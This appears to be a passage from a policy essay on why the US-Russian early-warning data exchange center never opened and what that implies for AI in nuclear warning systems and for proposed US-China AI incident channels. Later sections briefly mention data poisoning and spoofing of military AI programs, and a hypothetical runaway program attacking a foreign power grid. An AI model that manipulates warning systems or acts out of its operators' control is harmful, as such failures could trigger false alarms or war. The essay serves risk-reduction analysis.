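The Colorado center showed that officers from the two countries could work together soon after a serious political rift, and that the Pentagon was willing to show Russians its processed data. It is weaker evidence for the legal explanation. The Americans used their own base and equipment there, so they faced no Russian taxes or construction claims, and the officers were at work within months. But the center also lasted less than four weeks, ran on American data and had a fixed deadline, and any of these might explain its success.

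Disputes over missile defense explain the delay better in some periods than in others. The change of administration clearly delayed the project in 2001, and the new team cared more about missile defense than about working with Russia. Some people in Washington also saw early-warning aid as a bargaining chip. At the Cato seminar, Hank Cooper of High Frontier, a group that promoted missile defense, suggested offering Russia help with its warning system in exchange for concessions on the defenses the United States wanted. Russia reversed this approach with its threat of April 2007, which made cooperation on warning depend on American restraint in Poland.

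Missile defense made an agreement politically harder to reach, but it was not the only obstacle. Russian lawyers were still making concessions in June 2008, when the United States planned to base missile interceptors in Poland. Obama later changed that plan, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that efforts to open the data exchange center intensified, but the exchange center still did not open.

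Secrecy seems to have mattered less than lack of interest. Russian officials did cite the secrets of their warning system in 2007, but the memorandum required only processed data, and Moscow was offering data from two of its radars that same year. Steinbruner argues that both security bureaucracies regarded the 1998 initiative as a symbolic exercise that should not change their surveillance practices. Their later conduct fits this view well. The Russian government had no position two weeks before a major meeting, the Americans took more than nine months to arrange an answer to a question about building security, and Washington expected to send nobody above the rank of colonel or its civilian equivalent to the August 2008 talks. None of this looks like deliberate sabotage. Nobody with enough authority seems to have cared enough to make a tax official and a contracts lawyer finish the job,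 which probably explains more of the delay than any dispute over principle.

The last explanation is that Russia needed the center less as it rebuilt its own warning system. This is partly true of the radars, since the one at Armavir was new, but the satellites got worse. Ryabikhin cites a report in the newspaper Kommersant that at the end of 2014 Russia had three old warning satellites left, one of them broken and the other two covering their targets for only a few hours a day. So Russia, if anything, needed American satellite data more when the memorandum expired than when Putin signed it. Large investments in new radars and satellites may have reduced the need later, but the project was already over by then.

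Russian officers may have valued satellites less than Americans assumed. Ryabikhin writes that satellites only speed up detection, by about a minute compared with radar. An officer who saw them that way, rather than as an independent check on radar, would have had little reason to push for access to American ones.

### What the two countries still report

The center's failure also held back the December 2000 agreement on advance notices. The U.S. State Department wrote in 2008 that the tax and liability disputes had impeded both. Russia gave launch notices for years under an international alternative, the voluntary Hague Code of Conduct, but stopped in about 2008, complaining that the United States and others did not do the same. Collina reports that the United States agreed in May 2010 to announce most of its launches, reportedly in the hope that Russia would resume its notices.

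New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, according to TASS's *Strategic arms agreements between the Soviet Union/Russia and the US*. Much of its data exchange had ended earlier. According to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, after Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, the United States withheld its twice-yearly figures, notices on the status and location of its nuclear forces, and telemetry (radioed flight data) from its missile tests.

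The 1988 launch-notification agreement is separate from New START and stayed in force when that treaty expired in February 2026, so each country must still announce its long-range missile launches in advance. When Russia suspended New START, its foreign ministry said it would keep sending these notices. The 1971 accidents agreement also remains in force. But a legal duty to send notices doesn't guarantee that every one has arrived since New START expired. The notices pass between governments, so outsiders usually learn of one only when an official mentions it.

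## How far is the center a precedent for AI in warning systems and the military?

Writers on military AI often look to the Cold War for models, but they have almost entirely overlooked the center. No work on AI that cites it by name has turned up, though a longer search might find one. The closest match is in an appendix to *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), an Institute for Security and Technology study sponsored by the US State Department. The appendix lists "joint data centers" among the channels that nuclear powers could use in an AI incident, but gives no example. The study cites Ryabikhin's paper on Russian early warning, which covers the center, so the entry may have been written with the center in mind. Pacific Forum names the center and blames its failure on disputes over missile defense and trust, but does so in a history of launch notices.

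The precedents cited in writing on AI are mostly agreements that were carried out. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) cites the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, through which Russia kept sharing information about missile launches after it invaded Ukraine. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026) uses the same centers as a model. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) draws on the 1963 hotline and on US-Soviet agreements of 1972 and 1989 about dangerous encounters between their armed forces. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) uses the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons.

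People who want to persuade rivals to cooperate have good reason to choose cases in which rivals did. But that choice leaves out the center, which never opened even though the two governments had agreed on its data, staff and street address. The AI proposals therefore contain no comparison with the center.

### What AI adds to early warning

Nuclear forces have used automation and some forms of AI for decades, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). The type of software has changed. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish rules-based programs, in which people write each if-then step, from machine learning, in which a program infers patterns from examples and gives probabilistic answers. The Soviet software that mistook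 reflected sunlight for missiles in 1983 was presumably rules-based, so engineers could look for the faulty rule. A neural network may contain no such rule, and its designers may be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

In a warning center, machine learning could classify what a sensor detects, for instance by judging whether a bright spot is a missile or sunlight on a cloud. It could also merge readings from satellites, radars and other sources into one assessment.

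Merging is the riskier job, because it can undo the protection that separate sensors provide. The United States requires two systems to detect an attack independently. Suppose, purely for illustration, that satellites and radars each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. The chance that both do so on the same day is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

or about once in 2,700 years. Now let a single program interpret both sets of readings, and suppose that on one day in 100,000 it makes an error that causes both to look like an attack. The combined chance is roughly

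1/1,000,000 + 1/100,000 = 11/1,000,000,

or about once in 250 years. The program fails a hundred times less often than either sensor, yet it makes a confirmed false alarm eleven times as likely. Participants in a February 2026 roundtable, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes, also thought that merging early-warning data might increase the risk of accidental error.

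Combining data from different sensors can also prevent a false alarm. In 1995, a program that compared the Olenegorsk radar track with satellite data, which apparently showed no launches, could have lowered its estimate of the likelihood of an attack within seconds. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* and list greater confidence in warnings among the possible benefits.

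The 1995 rocket also illustrates the shortage of training data. Hruby and Miller describe "brittle failure", in which a program breaks down in a situation outside its training. Engineers have data on missile launches, but less on new missiles and very little on warning-system failures, so they would have to simulate the rest. A program trained on Tridents and the smaller rockets Andøya usually fired might well have classified the Black Brant XII as a Trident with great confidence.

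An adversary could also cause errors by planting misleading examples in the training data (data poisoning) or by crafting a signal that fools the finished program (spoofing). A Future of Life Institute policy brief, based on talks between experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, lists manipulated warning systems and poor synthetic data among the ways a war could start.

Officers might then trust the machine too much, a problem known as automation bias. The Institute for Security and Technology's 2023 study included an exercise in which players advised a government during a fictional crisis. Some argued that leaders learn how far to doubt a human source but not an algorithm. Others thought that people overrate human sources as well. The players were wary of many of the AI systems, yet willing to leave them running during the crisis, partly to find out how accurate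 they were. This was a single exercise, but it suggests that distrust alone will not stop people from using an unproven system in a crisis. Podvig remarked that officers who distrust their equipment are slower to believe its warnings, but that would offer little reassurance if the new equipment was usually right.

Experts disagree about whether AI would give leaders more time. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests it could, because a program can recognize patterns faster than a person. But software cannot slow down a missile or let a radar detect one over the horizon, so in early warning it can save only the time that people and older programs now spend interpreting data.

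The roundtable participants worried that faster systems would leave less time for judgment and correction. One argued that diplomacy between people helps to calm a crisis because it is slow. Players in the 2023 exercise feared "flash wars", in which automated systems on each side react to each other before anyone can intervene, much as trading programs have caused sudden stock-market crashes. The loss of time matters most for launch on warning. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that leaders may have days or weeks in other situations.

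It is hard to establish how much of this is already in use. The roundtable participants assumed that AI is part of some nuclear command systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* (June 2025) expects AI's role in US nuclear command to grow first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. SIPRI (2026) has surveyed the public record on China, India and the United States, but Mennesson and Harjani found in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2025) that Washington and Beijing are both opaque about how they use AI in nuclear command.

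Governments have been more open about what AI will not do. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces said the next month that replacing a human in that decision was "currently impractical". But Shaw and colleagues warn that keeping a human in charge may not be enough if AI undermines the information that person relies on. The center was meant to guard against unreliable information by giving the officer who receives a warning somewhere else to check it.

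### Proposals to share test results and report incidents

Shoker and colleagues come closest to the center's idea of exchanging data. Two of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The group wants governments to share the results of tests on military AI models, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behavior, and evaluations, which measure how well or how safely a model performs set tasks.

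The exchange could begin among countries that have signed a US-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Rivals could also hold private exercises and observe a model's behavior directly. If they came to trust each other, they could then share the prompts their testers had used. A government that had disclosed a weakness would be more believable if it later blamed an incident on it.

Shoker and colleagues admit that such tests give only a partial view, because nobody has time to explore everything a large model might do. The exchange would also serve a different purpose from the center's. A test result describes how a system behaved earlier, so it is more like an advance launch notice than a live report. It could help a duty officer understand what kinds of mistakes to expect from a warning program, but not determine whether a particular alarm is real.

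Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), propose a channel closer to live reporting, through which the United States and China would notify each other of urgent AI incidents, such as a malfunctioning autonomous system, the theft of a powerful model, or a compromised AI system that attacks infrastructure in several countries. The existing links are poorly suited to this. The telephone link between the two defense ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and China did not answer calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after the United States bombed its Belgrade embassy in 1999 or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

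The proposed channel would be formally recognized, voluntary and limited to the United States and China. Officials would use it routinely so that it would work when they needed it. It would carry technical facts about accidents, loss of control and misuse by third parties, but not intelligence, arguments over blame or information about attacks that one state had clearly made on the other. Civilian agencies would run it, since governments are quick to cut military contacts when relations worsen. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the US side, with help from the US government's AI testing body, and that China's foreign ministry or internet regulator run the Chinese side.

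The center would have met some of these conditions. It would have been bilateral and limited to technical reports, and its officers would have practiced every day. But it was a military institution, and the Kosovo crisis interrupted the negotiations. Officers from both countries were working together in Colorado within months, though, so military contacts can also recover quickly when both sides have a deadline.

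Others want a broader forum. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, model their proposal on a US-Chinese agreement on consultations about military safety at sea. The two countries would develop shared definitions, exchange information regularly, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Su and colleagues suggest hotlines for military AI, which they think could be especially useful between India and Pakistan. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, sees confidence-building measures as a way forward while global talks are deadlocked.

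Washington and Beijing have taken some steps in this direction. After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in 2026, China's foreign ministry said the two countries would establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would also start discussing a protocol to keep powerful AI models from non-state actors, as Elmgren and Koh report. That September the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A later SIPRI essay (2026) treats the September summit as progress and makes recommendations for the next talks.

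The hotline and the defense telephone link exist, but the incident channel has only been announced, as the warning center had been in September 1998. The plan for the center was never carried out, which is a reason not to count the channel as a working institution until officials are using it.

### Testing the comparison

Both sides can observe a missile launch, so each country could have checked many of the other's reports against its own sensor readings and would eventually have noticed false or missing ones. An AI failure may leave no outward trace. If a program in an American warning center misreads a satellite image and an officer overrules it, Moscow and Beijing would learn of the mistake only if Washington told them, and they could not check the account. This makes a voluntary channel weaker for AI than for missiles, because a government could hide its most embarrassing failures.

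The gap is narrower when a failure crosses a border. If a runaway program attacked another country's power grid, that country would see the damage but might not know whether anyone had intended it. A prompt report from the program's owner could then be very useful, especially if the owner had already disclosed the weakness that caused the attack.

The comparison is much stronger for false alarms in early warning. Suppose an AI program in Moscow reports an American attack. Russian officers need to know whether any missiles have taken off, and American sensor data can help them find out even if nobody understands why the program raised the alarm. The check would be less useful if both countries had trained their programs on similar simulated launches, since the programs might then make the same mistake. The check would also require a way to report that no launches had been detected, which the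 2000 memorandum left out.

Another advantage of launch reports was that the negotiators could agree on most of their contents. A launch has a time, a place and a compass heading. An AI malfunction may begin weeks before anyone notices, in a model that is running in dozens of places at once, and there is no agreed list of malfunction types. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and urgently requires a large-scale response. Their definition excludes gradual declines in performance. That is sensible for an emergency line, but it could leave out a warning program that was slowly becoming less reliable. The definition might also leave out a false alarm that officers caught in time.

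Elmgren and Koh suggest starting from existing templates, such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. But even people from the same country can use a term differently. In the 2023 exercise, technical researchers used "explainability" for methods that make a model's workings easier to understand, while policymakers often meant an expert's ability to explain the result to them. Such a misunderstanding could be serious in a crisis.

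Private companies also build much of the most advanced AI, whereas governments controlled the sensors that would have supplied the center. A government cannot report a malfunction that a company has not told it about, and Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that neither country has a mature domestic system for collecting such reports. The 2000 memorandum based responsibility for reporting rockets on who owned or controlled them, a rule that would be hard to apply to AI. If an American company publishes a model and a Chinese company modifies it and runs it in Singapore, at least two governments could each claim that another government should report the model's failures.

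Feeding foreign reports directly into an automated warning system creates a further danger, because the rival would control one of the system's inputs and could use it for spoofing. Even reports sent in good faith could mislead the system. The center's reports would not have included margins of error, so a program might count one missile as two when the Russian and American figures differed slightly, whereas an officer could ask the American at the next desk. The center's separate screens would have kept the American data out of the Russian assessment until a person had considered it. This separation looks rather clumsy and takes time, but anyone designing a modern version would have good reason to keep it.

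Some of the center's approach carries over to AI. The American reports would have described what was detected without revealing which sensor detected it. Shoker and colleagues argue that test results can likewise show what a model does while revealing little about how its developers built it. Technical participants in the 2023 study also thought countries could agree on open standards without giving away sensitive methods. Others warned that a rival might use detailed test procedures to improve its own systems. In early warning that would not be entirely bad, since a more reliable Russian or Chinese system is less likely to mistake a research rocket for an attack.

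The harder problem is that a test result can expose a weakness. If a government reported that its program confuses certain clouds with missiles, an adversary might learn how to trigger a false alarm or hide a real attack. By contrast, Russia could not work out how to blind an American satellite from a report that a missile took off from California at noon. Governments would probably share overall scores and descriptions of their testing long before they shared the failures that matter most.

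The legal lesson applies more directly to AI. Elmgren and Koh argue that an incident channel would cost little, but the center was also cheap and never opened. A channel between existing offices would at least avoid customs duties and construction claims. A jointly staffed center would raise both issues again, along with the question of which country should host it.

Any exchange about AI would probably raise legal questions of its own. A company that reported a malfunction might be sued, and its test results might contain trade secrets. In 2008, the lawyers left open the question of how to protect American contractors from liability. In an AI exchange, the contractors might own the systems whose failures the two governments wanted to report, so negotiators would need to settle the companies' duties and protections before announcing an opening date.
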